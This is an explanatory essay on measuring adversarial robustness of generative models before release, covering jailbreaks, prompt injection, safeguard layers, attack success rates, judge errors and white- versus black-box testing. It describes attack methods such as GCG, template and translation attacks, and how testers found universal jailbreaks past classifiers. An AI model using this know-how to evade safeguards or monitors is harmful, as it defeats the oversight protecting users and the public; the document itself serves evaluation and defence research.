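# Can adversarial robustness measurements support the decision to release a generative model?

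## What is tested before release, and what does the decision need to know?

A generative model is a machine-learning system that produces text, images, computer code or other material on request. The most capable ones can help a graduate student fix a failed virology experiment or a network administrator find a hole in a firewall, and people who intend harm could use the same help. Developers therefore add safeguards, meaning any measures to stop misuse. Adversarial robustness is how well the safeguards work when someone is trying to defeat them. To measure it before a release, developers and outside testers attack the safeguards and report how often the attacks succeed, usually as a percentage.

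The people deciding on the release want to know how much harm outsiders would do with the model, and whether the benefit to people who would use it well justifies accepting that harm. Inferring this from the percentage takes several steps, each of which has to be justified.

### The layers of safeguards

The innermost layer is the model's own training. A developer can filter dangerous material out of the training data, then train the model to refuse harmful requests, typically by having people rate its answers and rewarding the kind they prefer. Developers also collect attacks that have worked and train the model to refuse those. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, developers need examples of a failure before they can train against it, so people who invent new attacks have an initial advantage.

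Trained refusals sometimes fail, so developers also put separate programs around the model to check its inputs and outputs. Such monitors are now standard for frontier models, as Google researchers note in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), its account of testing a family of three models before their launch in July 2026, describes its monitors in some detail. In the two more capable models, Sol and Terra, small classifiers read the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) as it writes. If the pattern resembles the run-up to a harmful answer, the system pauses the text going to the user while a second check examines the content, then blocks the answer or lets it continue. In all three models, a fast classifier also sorts messages by topic and passes anything that touches on dangerous biology, chemistry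 or cybersecurity to a slower model, which compares the answer with a list of threats and blocks high-risk answers. On OpenAI's own deliberately difficult test set, this two-stage system flagged 94.8% of the high-risk biology material and 80.6% of the high-risk cybersecurity material.

The outer layer applies to customers rather than individual messages. OpenAI can review, restrict or close an account used for repeated probing, and vetted professionals can apply for more permissive access. The British government's AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sorts safeguards into three groups: system safeguards, which stop a person with access from getting harmful behaviour out of the system; access safeguards, which deny that person access; and maintenance safeguards, which keep the others effective as new attacks appear.

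Developers layer safeguards because each one misses some attacks. Attackers can often get past text filters with disguised or indirect wording, according to *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), and can spread a harmful request over several turns of conversation; classifiers on internal activations are often harder to evade, though they need calibration. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says that all current techniques have flaws but can protect much better in layers. The improvement depends on whether the layers miss the same attacks. If two filters each miss one attack in ten and their misses are unrelated, about one attack in a hundred gets past both, but if their misses coincide, one in ten still does. OpenAI trains its models' refusals separately from its classifiers for this reason.

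Layering also means that testing one safeguard does not show how well they all work together. The main jailbreak evaluation in the GPT-5.6 card runs without the production classifiers, so a jailbreak that succeeds there might still be blocked before the answer reaches a customer.

### Attacks, and how testers count them

Suppose a bank runs a chatbot that is meant to discuss only banking. A customer who gets it to write a poem has found a jailbreak, an input with which a user gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Now suppose a customer asks the chatbot to summarise a brochure, and the brochure's author has hidden a line in it telling the chatbot to recommend a particular savings account. This is prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in material the model reads make it act against its user's intent. This attacker has no account with the bank, so the bank can't stop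 the attack by closing accounts.

Before opening the chatbot to the public, the bank asks people to attack it. This is called red teaming, which techUK (2024), a British trade association, describes as experts interacting with a model and trying to break its safeguards. Software can also do much of this work. OpenAI reports using over 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6.

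Say the bank's testers choose twenty off-topic requests and try each one five times. Seven of the hundred attempts work, on six of the twenty requests. The attack success rate is then 7% if the unit is the attempt, and 30% if the unit is the request. Both figures are correct, so a rate without its unit is close to useless. A judge, who may be a person or another model, also had to rule that the limerick was off-topic. With real harmful requests, the ruling is often much less obvious. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) also use a banking chatbot as their example in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*. They add that a rate from one session may not reproduce in the next, and that comparing applications by rate alone can mislead, because the requests have to suit the application.

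Testers worry most about the universal jailbreak, a single technique that works across most of the harmful requests in a domain. In the bank's case, it would be one form of words that elicits limericks, horoscopes and football scores alike. Testers set different thresholds for calling a jailbreak universal. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that runs a public ranking of safeguards, requires success on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The outside red teams that OpenAI engaged for GPT-5.6 started with a looser rule, which required forbidden output on "multiple examples", and then tried the candidate jailbreaks on longer tasks.

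### Who is attacking

These counts mean little without a threat model, which is a description of who the attacker is, what they want, what access they have, and what time and money they have. For the bank, the attacker might be a bored customer with an ordinary account and ten free minutes.

OpenAI's threat model for biology centres on novices trying to make and use a known biological or chemical agent, with experts modifying a known agent as a further concern. OpenAI assumes that these people would need tailored help over many steps, so it worries less about one harmful answer than about a method that keeps producing them. The reasoning for cybersecurity is similar. A serious attack takes dozens to hundreds of turns with the model, and the attackers OpenAI has in mind include mid-tier states and criminal groups targeting industrial control systems or international banks. The assumption that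 attackers need prolonged help seems reasonable, but the testing depends on it. If a single answer could do serious damage, searching for universal jailbreaks would be the wrong test.

Access ranges from black-box testing, where the tester can only send inputs and read outputs, as an ordinary user would, to white-box testing, where the tester has the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up) and can inspect its internals. The attack budget is the number of attempts, or the amount of money, computing or expert time, that the attacker may use. Access and budget can each change the verdict on the same safeguards. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that FAR.AI ran a systematic search, built from publicly documented techniques, against four leading models. Finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 on xAI's Grok 4.5 and about $278 on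 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found none on GPT-5.6 Sol or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which FAR.AI expressed as a cost above $14,200.

Yet the AI Security Institute, testing GPT-5.6 Sol for OpenAI, found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round, often within hours. Its testers could see the exact policy wording and how the classifiers labelled each message, which no customer can. OpenAI worked to fix the reported jailbreaks before launch, so the two teams may not have attacked exactly the same system. But the difference in access and expertise probably explains much of the gap between their results.

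### What "release" can mean

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes release as a gradient of six levels, from fully closed to fully open, each with trade-offs. Four positions on this gradient matter most for misuse.

Internal use is the most closed form of release. Outsiders cannot send the model anything, but staff can misuse it, thieves can steal it, and the model itself may behave badly. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* relays an Anthropic spokesperson's remark that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats internal deployment as a separate stage, with alignment tests and close monitoring. The next form is access for trusted partners, such as the verified security professionals to whom OpenAI gives more permissive versions of its models. After that comes the public interface,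 which is either an app or an API through which customers' own software sends requests. The advantage of both hosted forms is that the developer can enforce its policies, monitor use and revoke access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) calls this "structured access", a term it credits to Shevlane.

The fourth form is open-weight release, the publication of the weights themselves, so that anyone can run and alter the model.

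A developer can reverse the first three. Claude Fable 5 was unavailable for about three weeks in the summer of 2026, after the United States government restricted its export, and returned with safeguards that also block some clearly benign uses, according to Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*. Withdrawal stops further use, though it does not undo what users have already learned or built, and the developer of a hosted model can roll out a repair to every user at once. The developer of an open-weight model can do neither. Hosting sites can take copies down, which deters casual misusers, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, motivated people can still find or keep a copy, and no one can make them install a fix. They can also retrain the model to remove its refusals. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research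 Priorities* (2026) therefore lists testing for worst-case misuse before release, including deliberate retraining, among its priorities for such models.

Who uses a model depends on more than the form of its release. *Beyond Release* (2025) points out that an easy user interface can let malicious people with few computer skills use even a closed model, and good threat models account for this.

### The choice and its costs

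The release decision is rarely a yes or no, because a developer can also restrict the model to certain users, delay it, add safeguards, or combine these measures. The framework of the South Korean company Naver, as summarised in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, includes most of these options. Under it, the company deploys and monitors low-risk systems, opens systems with some risk only to authorised users or withholds them until further safety measures are in place, and does not deploy high-risk systems.

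Releasing a model too freely can enable harm. Restricting it too much also does harm, which is easier to overlook because it falls on people who never get an answer. Delay is expensive for the developer. When Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in late November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Delay also keeps the model from people who would use it for protection. OpenAI argues that GPT-5.6 is better at finding and repairing software flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks, so broad access currently favours defenders. OpenAI sells that access, but its argument is good if the claim about capabilities is right.

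Added safeguards can also block legitimate use. OpenAI says that its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, but acknowledges that they create friction for benign users. In biology, by contrast, the model's trained refusals became less strict. From GPT-5.5 to Sol, the share of benign requests that the model did not wrongly refuse rose from 91.7% to 98.9% on OpenAI's test, while the share of safe responses to the most severe requests fell from 95.8% to 94.3%.

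An attack success rate measures only how often attacks work, so a model that refused every request would get a perfect score despite being useless. *FORTRESS* (2025), a benchmark of 500 adversarial prompts written by experts, pairs each prompt with a benign version so that testers can see how often a model with a low risk score also refuses harmless requests.

### From a count to a decision

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents an example for misuse safeguards. Any release decision that uses attack figures relies on such an argument, even if the developer never writes it down.

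For example, OpenAI took the best universal jailbreak from its automated search and tested it on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's capability. With the safeguards on, the jailbreak succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks. This fell to 0% after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

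1. **From the successes counted to the rate for that kind of attack.** The test recorded no successes, and the reader infers that this jailbreak will rarely or never work on the deployed system. The inference fails if the tasks, the number of attempts or the judge do not represent the attack as people would really use it.
2. **From that rate to the best attack that real attackers will find.** OpenAI had seen this jailbreak and adjusted its defences to it, whereas attackers are free to look for another. The inference fails if they find something that no tester tried, and the AI Security Institute expected further red teaming to turn up jailbreaks similar to those it had reported.
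3. **From the best attack to the harm that follows.** What counts here is the capability gain: what a successful attack gives the attacker beyond what other available tools already give. In the draft rating scheme of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, it is the most important dimension, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. The inference fails in one direction if a weaker model would have done the job anyway, and in the other if a rare success is enough for a catastrophe.
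4. **From the harm to the decision.** The estimate has to meet a standard, and the costs of holding back have to go on the scales as well. This step fails if nobody has settled beforehand how much harm is too much. Companies' safety frameworks typically contain no explicit quantitative risk thresholds, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which leaves room for two developers with the same estimate to reach opposite decisions.

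## What does an attack success rate measure?

In one afternoon, the bank's testers got seven successes in a hundred attempts. The bank wants to know how often its customers will get poems out of the chatbot, and the 7% is useful only as an estimate of that. The exact quantity a tester wants to estimate is called the estimand. Developers and researchers often publish attack success rates without stating the estimand.

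Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) work out the consequences in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, a position paper from a group at Microsoft. They start with a hypothetical medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new drug survive for three years, against 40% on the standard treatment. Those percentages describe the patients in the trial. Saying that other patients would benefit too is an inference, and saying that the drug is better is a further judgement, since it may have bad side effects or cost too much. People who compare attack success rates take both steps, usually without saying so. Jailbreak research also commonly makes comparisons like that between two-year survival on one drug and three-year survival on another, which no medical researcher would make.

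### The formal set-up

A tester has a harmful request P and a target system L, which gives a response L(P). An attack is a transformation τ that turns P into a different prompt τ(P), perhaps by adding a suffix or wrapping the request in a story. A judge J scores the response to τ(P) as 1 for success or 0 for failure. The attack success rate is an average of these scores.

To define what the average estimates, Chouldechova and colleagues add a probabilistic threat model with three parts:

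- **s**, the true success criterion, which is the verdict an ideal expert would give on each response;
- **D**, a distribution over harmful requests, which fixes what attackers ask for and how often;
- **C**, the conditions, meaning the attacker's access, resources, knowledge and other constraints.

The estimand, α, is the probability that an attack under conditions C meets the standard s on a request picked at random from D. For a single attempt with the attack τ, this is

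α = Pr[ s(L(τ(P)); P) = 1 ], with P drawn from D.

Nobody observes s or D directly, so the tester uses the judge J in place of s and a finite list of requests in place of D.

On this account, a comparison of two attack success rates is meaningful if it meets two conditions. The first, conceptual coherence, is that a difference between the estimands would be evidence for the claim about safety. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate measures its own estimand well. A larger sample can't fix a comparison that fails either condition, because it reduces only random error. An ordinary confidence interval also covers only random error.

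The argument applies only to red teaming that aims at a measurement. A tester does not need to define an estimand to show that the system can fail, because one working jailbreak is enough.

### Which requests, and which attacks?

An attack success rate can be misleading if the list of requests includes some that the model is allowed to answer. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a list of 160 supposedly harmful requests, which Chu and colleagues wrote to match categories in AI companies' usage policies. Even without a jailbreak, the models that Chu and colleagues tested "failed" on between 31% and 52% of them. But one request asks for tips on using adult dating apps, which no reasonable reading of those policies forbids. Of the ten requests about political activities, answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, seven are borderline and two are clearly fine. Chu and colleagues reported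 attack success rates above 80% in this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and presented this as striking given OpenAI's ban, but it is much less striking if most of the requests were not clearly banned.

Repeated requests also skew the attack success rate, though less obviously. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) points out that 24 of the 520 requests in AdvBench, a popular list, ask for bomb-making instructions. If a model is weak on bombs and strong elsewhere, the rate counts that same weakness 24 times.

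Differences in attack success rate between categories of harm are also hard to interpret, because nobody calibrates the difficulty of the requests. A list's hate speech requests may be much harder for the system to handle safely than its adult content requests. Chouldechova and colleagues allow that the comparison makes sense if each set of requests reflects what real users ask. The rates then show where the system misbehaves more often in practice, though not that it is inherently weaker there.

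An attack success rate also depends on how the researcher chooses the attacks. A researcher can tune an attack on the same requests used to score it, or on separate ones, which is a harder test for the attack. The researcher can also use one attack for every request, or pick the best attack for each. Suppose there are ten attacks, and each succeeds on a different tenth of the requests. The best single attack then has a success rate of 10%, but picking the best attack for each request gives a rate of 100%. Researchers have used the name "Top-1" for both figures.

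The threat model determines which success rate a release decision needs. If the worry is a universal jailbreak that a novice could copy from a forum, the relevant figure is the success rate of one attack on new requests. The success rate of attacks tailored to each request is more relevant if the worry is an expert who can do that tailoring.

### How attempts are pooled

Testers often count an attack on a request as successful if it works in any one of several responses, so the success rate depends on how many responses they collect. Chouldechova and colleagues' main example is a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, which compared a new attack with an established one called GCG. The new attack varies the settings that control how randomly a model picks its words. GCG searches for a string of odd characters to add to the request. Huang and colleagues reported that their attack succeeded on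 89% of requests to Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta, and that GCG succeeded on 31%.

For GCG, however, they generated one response per request. For their own attack, they generated eight responses under each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and judged only the one that a scoring model rated most promising. If each response to a request has a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. Their 89% estimates how often the response selected from 392 succeeds, while GCG's 31% estimates how often a single response does. The comparison therefore can't show which attack is more effective, although GCG may still be the weaker one.

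Chouldechova and colleagues then reran the attack on two Llama 2 models, collecting 49 responses per request under each setting. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% under almost all settings, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose as the settings became more random. So the advantage came largely from combining random settings with many tries.

Chouldechova and colleagues also put Chu and colleagues' 160 requests to Llama 2 7B without any jailbreak, fifty times each at a high level of randomness, and got at least one success on 83% of them. In the original study, the best of the 17 jailbreaks had scored 88% with about fifty tries, and many had scored below 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues used a different judge, so they do not treat 83% and 88% as strictly comparable. The 83% is also a poor guide to danger, because they dispute the harmfulness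 of these requests. Still, the result suggests that researchers with a new jailbreak should first check that it works better than repeating the unaltered request.

Changing how attempts are pooled can even reverse the ranking of two attacks. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request and another that wraps it in a science-fiction story. On Vicuna, a small open-weight model, the rewriting attack succeeded on 64% of requests and the story attack on 32% when the first could collect up to 25 responses and the second only one. When each could collect at most five, the story attack succeeded on 66% and the rewriting attack on 16%. The rewriting attack was also cut from five starting points to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal. Still, a success rate reported without the number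 of attempts has no definite estimand.

### Successes that help nobody

Early jailbreak papers often counted any response without a refusal as a success. One paper from 2023 reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic broke GPT-4's safeguards 43% of the time. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this, the model did answer, but its answers were mostly vague or incoherent, and its instructions for a bomb contained nothing anyone could act on.

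Their alternative, StrongREJECT, has a language model check whether the response is a refusal, and rate how specific and how convincing it is. With the ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the score is

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A refusal scores zero, and so does a willing answer with no content.

To test this, Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate 1,361 responses obtained from four models with 17 jailbreak methods. On a scale from 0 to 1, a simple search for refusal phrases overstated success by 0.48 on average, compared with 0.01 for StrongREJECT. The phrase search also tended to rank less effective jailbreaks higher. Its ranking had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, while two versions of StrongREJECT reached 0.85 and 0.90.

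Souly and colleagues think the main reason is that jailbreaks tend to make a model less capable as well as more willing. They tried their jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model whose makers had trained away its refusals, so the jailbreaks could change only its competence. The jailbreaks that best overcame refusals in other models tended to produce the worst answers from Dolphin. The same jailbreaks lowered GPT-4o's scores on harmless exam questions. However, the best jailbreak in OpenAI's CyberGym test left GPT-5.6's score almost unchanged, so a tester has to measure the loss of capability for each attack.

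Counting every response without a refusal as a success can still overstate how well an attack works. In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues tested a translation attack in four languages, including Scots Gaelic, on three small models with 50 requests each. The attack succeeded in 96.0% of these 150 cases according to a search for refusal phrases, 62.7% according to a trained classifier, and 2.7% according to a language model that followed StrongREJECT's instructions. They had not validated the language model judge on their own data, so its low figure alone is not proof. But they also read the 50 final Vicuna responses chosen by the classifier's selection step, and 31 simply translated the request back into English.

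The criterion s has to depend on the harm the tester is worried about, so usefulness is not always the right standard. Instructions for a weapon have to be correct before they help anyone, but a threatening letter can do harm as soon as somebody sends it. One definition of s may therefore not work for a whole list of requests.

### How often judges are wrong

Even with a clear definition of success, the judge will misapply it to some responses. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in Garak, a widely used open-source program that attacks a model automatically and reports success rates. Most of Garak's built-in judges are fixed rules that look for particular words or patterns. The team ran 25 categories of attack on three models and collected about 23,000 pairs of prompts and responses. They then rejudged the same responses using a general-purpose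 language model, Grok 4.1, in place of Garak's own judges.

In 22 of the 25 categories, the two judges disagreed on more than 5% of the responses. In six they disagreed on more than half, and in the one that tests whether a model goes along with false claims, they disagreed on 97%. When judges disagree this much, the success rate depends more on the choice of judge than on the model.

To find out which judge was better, Erez and colleagues had a third model, GPT-5.2, label responses in the 22 unstable categories. Garak's judges matched its labels 72% of the time and Grok matched them 89% of the time, although Garak's rules matched more often than Grok in four categories. These figures, which the paper calls accuracies, measure agreement with another language model. To check GPT-5.2, the first author alone labelled 200 responses and agreed with it on 93% of them. In 10 of the 14 disagreements,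 GPT-5.2 had counted a success where the human saw a failure. The evidence that judges disagree is therefore much stronger than the evidence about which one is right.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compares six published judges with human labels on two sets of responses. The most useful figure is the false positive rate, the share of failed attacks that a judge counts as successes. It was 5.8% on one set and 3.9% on the other for the best judge, JADES, which breaks each request into smaller questions and scores the answers separately. JADES's inventors also created one of the two sets, but JADES came first on both.

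A judge with high accuracy can still be misleading. The judge from the JailbreakBench benchmark classified 85.5% of the responses in one set correctly, but only 64.7% of the responses it labeled as successful attacks actually were. Real successes were fairly rare in that set, so even a modest rate of false alarms produced a large share of the successes it counted.

### Correcting the rate

If the tester knows how often the judge errs, some arithmetic can undo the damage. Sensitivity is the share of real successes that the judge recognises. The judge's count consists of the real successes it recognises plus the failures it mistakes for successes, so on average

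observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues adapted it to language models that grade other models (*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, 2025). The correction assumes that the judge does better than guessing, meaning that its sensitivity exceeds its false positive rate (*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, 2026).

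Suppose a judge labels 5% of responses as successful attacks. If its false positive rate is 4%, about the best that Mu found, and its sensitivity is 90%, the true success rate is (0.05 − 0.04) / (0.90 − 0.04), or about 1.2%. In 10,000 responses, there would be about 116 real successes. The judge would correctly flag about 105 of these and wrongly flag about 395 other responses, so nearly four in five of the 500 reported successes would be false.

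Lee and colleagues show that the observed rate is too high when the true rate is below a certain threshold and too low when it is above. For this judge the threshold is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.10), or about 29%. A well-defended model's true rate should be far below that, so its observed rate will tend to make it look weaker than it is. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes the same problem in content moderation, where the relative error from false positives grows as true cases become rarer. The same judge therefore becomes less adequate as safeguards improve and fewer attacks succeed.

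The corrected rate is also sensitive to small changes in the false positive rate. If the false positive rate were 3% instead of 4%, the corrected rate in the example would be 2.3%, about twice as high. At 5% it would be zero. At 6% the formula gives a negative number, which would mean that the error rates are wrong for these responses or that chance has distorted the counts.

Those error rates have to come from a calibration set, which is a sample of responses labelled by both people and the judge. The sample needs enough real successes to measure sensitivity, and attacks on a robust model may produce hardly any. A tester could use successful attacks on a weaker model instead. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the calibration set has a different mix of successes and failures, but only if the judge's mistakes depend only on whether the attack succeeded. That is a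 strong assumption, because responses differ widely in language, length and style.

A reported rate of zero needs the same scrutiny. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge that monitored automated transactions with customers and caught only about a fifth of the known patterns of failure. A 0% rate from such a judge sets no upper limit on the true rate unless people have independently labelled some of the cases, because a judge that cannot detect a kind of failure will report zero however often it happens.

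Pooling, which counts a request as broken if any of its responses is judged a success, makes false positives more likely. Nguyen and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which the judge wrongly counts 1% of failed responses as successes, its mistakes are independent, and the tester collects 50 responses per request. The judge would then count 39.5% of the requests as broken even if every attack had failed. They saw something similar when they put 50 unaltered requests to Llama 2 a hundred times each. All 50 requests succeeded at least once according to the search for refusal phrases, compared with 50% according to the language-model judge and about 42% according to one author's informal reading. So a tester who pools responses has to measure the judge's errors on the pooled verdict, not just on single responses.

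### Do flawed rates still rank systems correctly?

A developer might reply that this matters little when comparing systems. If the same judge marks every system on the same requests, its mistakes should affect them all alike, and the safest system should still rank first.

This is sometimes right. The observed rate rises in a straight line with the true rate as long as the judge's sensitivity exceeds its false positive rate. If the judge has the same error rates on every system, the observed rates therefore put the systems in the correct order, apart from random error. The gaps between the observed rates are smaller than the true gaps, at 86% of their size in the example above. The estimand, including the number of attempts, must also be the same for every system.

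Nguyen and colleagues' results fit this reply quite well. Averaging their eight attacks gives the following shares of requests broken:

| Judge | Vicuna | Qwen3 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 87% | 74% | 45% |
| Trained classifier | 28% | 18% | 15% |
| Language model with StrongREJECT's instructions | 47% | 23% | 10% |

The attack success rates vary greatly between judges, but all three judges rank the models in the same order. The comparison covers only three models and 50 requests, and Nguyen and colleagues do not claim that the differences are statistically significant.

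The reply fails when the judge makes different mistakes on different systems. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which attacks on systems A and B have the same true success rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, but it reports 46% for A and 60% for B. This happens if the judge detects 76% of the successful attacks on A and 90% of those on B, with false positive rates of 16% and 30% respectively. With those error rates, A would still look safer even if attacks on it succeeded up to 23 percentage points more often than attacks on B.

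Andriushchenko and colleagues found that their judges often mistook one kind of safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful answer, but rarely made this mistake with other models. They also used two judges to score their attack on two other Anthropic models. A rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A judge based on ChatGPT reversed which model looked safer, giving 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

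Correcting the rates does not help if the tester measures the judge's errors on one system and uses them to correct the rate for another. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tried this on two models' answers to exam questions. In biology, the judges were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for one model than for the other, and the method produced a confident estimate that the weaker model was ahead. It is safer to label some responses from every system. Chouldechova and colleagues similarly recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each system and each kind of attack.

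Rankings of attacks are even less reliable, because an attack often changes the style of the response, and style causes judging errors. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, translation ranked first of the eight attacks under the phrase search and last under the judge with StrongREJECT's instructions. Under that judge, an attack based on persuasion had the highest success rate, at 52.7%. A team that used the phrase search to choose its strongest attack for a release test would probably have chosen translation and learned very little about how well the safeguards resist attack.

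Even a correct ranking of models doesn't give the actual success rate, which a release decision often needs. Suppose a developer will release a model only if fewer than 2% of responses to attacks are real successes. In the worked example, the developer would hold the model back at the raw rate of 5% and release it at the corrected rate of 1.2%, even if the model ranked first by both rates. If the judge's false positive rate turned out to be 3% instead of 4%, the corrected rate would be 2.3%, and the developer would have to hold the model back.

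## What do white-box and black-box tests tell the person deciding?

The bank's testers got their seven poems by typing into the chatbot and reading its replies. If the bank had also let them see how close each message came to setting off a filter, they would probably have got more poems out of the same chatbot in the same afternoon. Anyone who relies on an attack success rate therefore needs to know what access the testers had and how it compares with the access real attackers will have.

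### What each kind of access allows

With only black-box access, a tester can try ideas by hand or use software to rewrite a request repeatedly until some version works. The tester can also use a transfer attack, which is developed on a different model with public weights and then tried on the target.

A white-box tester can use the model's weights to compute gradients. A gradient shows how small changes to each part of the input would affect the output, so the tester can calculate which changes look promising instead of guessing. GCG, the search for strings of odd characters, works this way. A white-box tester can also alter the model's activations as it runs, or retrain the model, which matters most if the developer publishes the weights.

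Grey-box access covers everything between white-box and black-box access. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026), which uses one attack of each kind, gives token probabilities as its example of a grey-box signal. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and a language model computes a probability for every possible next token. When an attack fails, a black-box tester sees only the refusal, but a tester with token probabilities might see that a rewording had raised the chance of a harmful answer from one in a million to one in a thousand, and would know to try similar rewordings.

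Token probabilities can also make the measurement more precise, because the tester can estimate how likely an output is without collecting many samples. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) mentions both this advantage and the risk to the developer that outsiders can work out details of a model's architecture from the probabilities.

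Filter scores similarly help an attacker by showing which changes bring a message closer to getting through. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving such scores to US and UK government testers. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave its private red teams an interface that behaved like the product but also showed the classifiers' real-time labels and the written reasoning of the model that decides what to block.

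Developers can also switch safeguards off layer by layer. Anthropic supplied versions of its models ranging from unprotected to fully protected, so that testers could develop an attack on an easy target and then refine it against harder ones. Testers can use a "helpful-only" model, which lacks the usual training to refuse, to see how much help an attacker could get if every safeguard failed.

A developer can exempt testers from the account bans that ordinary attackers risk. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that the company turned off its ban system while the AI Security Institute tested the company's biological safeguards.

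The usual labels don't specify whether a system's filters were on during a test. Charnock and colleagues classify a test with the filters off as black-box, because the tester still sees only inputs and outputs. One "black-box" attack success rate may therefore describe a model without safeguards, and another a model with all of them running. The labels also omit what the tester knows about the system, such as the exact wording of the policy that the filters enforce.

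### Why more access should give an upper bound

A white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can, simply by ignoring the extra information. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a paper on defences against adversarial inputs, therefore calls the black-box threat model a strict subset of the white-box one. Let α\*(black) be the success rate of the best possible black-box attack on a system, and α\*(white) that of the best possible white-box attack. If the system, the requests, the success criterion and the attack budget are the same, then

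α\*(black) ≤ α\*(white).

Knowing α\*(white) would be very useful to someone deciding on a release. If it were 2%, no customer could do better than 2%, and they wouldn't need to guess what customers might try.

But a white-box test measures only the success rate of the attacks that the testers ran. Apart from random error and mistakes by the judge, this rate cannot exceed α\*(white). The best black-box rate has the same unknown upper limit, so either rate could be higher. For example, testers could measure a white-box rate of 2%, and a customer could still find an attack that works 60% of the time.

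For image classifiers, the gap between the measured rate and the ceiling was often small. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, recall that gradient-based algorithms broke these classifiers' defences far more effectively than any human could, and needed little compute. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* explains that if a black-box attack did better than a white-box one, the defence had probably disrupted the gradient search without removing the weakness, so the tester needed a better search.

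### Why measured rates for language models break the bound

Gradients are less helpful with text than with images, because a program can adjust a pixel's colour by a tiny amount but has to replace one word with another. Even a small change in wording can change the model's behaviour in large and unpredictable ways. Nasr and colleagues call current gradient-based attacks "still unreliable" and say that skilled people routinely outperform existing automated attacks. The automated attacks are also slow. GCG's standard settings use 500 steps with 512 trial inputs each, or 256,000 trials, to produce a string of 20 tokens.

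*PAL* (2024) reports a comparison on Llama 2 7B in which three searches each ran for 1,000 steps:

| Search | Uses gradients? | Harmful requests broken |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | Yes | 56% |
| Improved GCG, random changes | No | 78% |
| Improved GCG | Yes | 94% |

The search without gradients beat the original GCG, which uses them, by 22 percentage points. When both searches had the same improvements, gradients again gave an advantage, as the bound would suggest. The original GCG also stopped improving after about 500 steps. A tester who saw it level off at 56% could easily have concluded that this was the model's limit, when a better search could reach 94%.

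The search without gradients still used the model's token probabilities, so strictly speaking, a grey-box method outperformed a white-box one. The model and methods are also old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. However, the problem with the bound does not depend on the exact percentages.

*Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024), a survey of red teaming, reports a wider gap. On GPT-3.5, Vicuna and Llama, a black-box method that varies human-written templates reached 100%, while gradient-based methods reached 20% to 40%. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the gradient-based methods, because OpenAI has not published GPT-3.5's weights and an attacker would have to compute the gradients on another model. The survey also reports that gradient-based methods held up better than prompt-based ones against added defences.

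Neither white-box nor black-box attacks are always stronger. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested 20 attacks on 11 models and found that the advantage of one category of attack over another could reverse when they excluded a single method. The strength of a test depends on which attacks the testers ran and how well they ran them.
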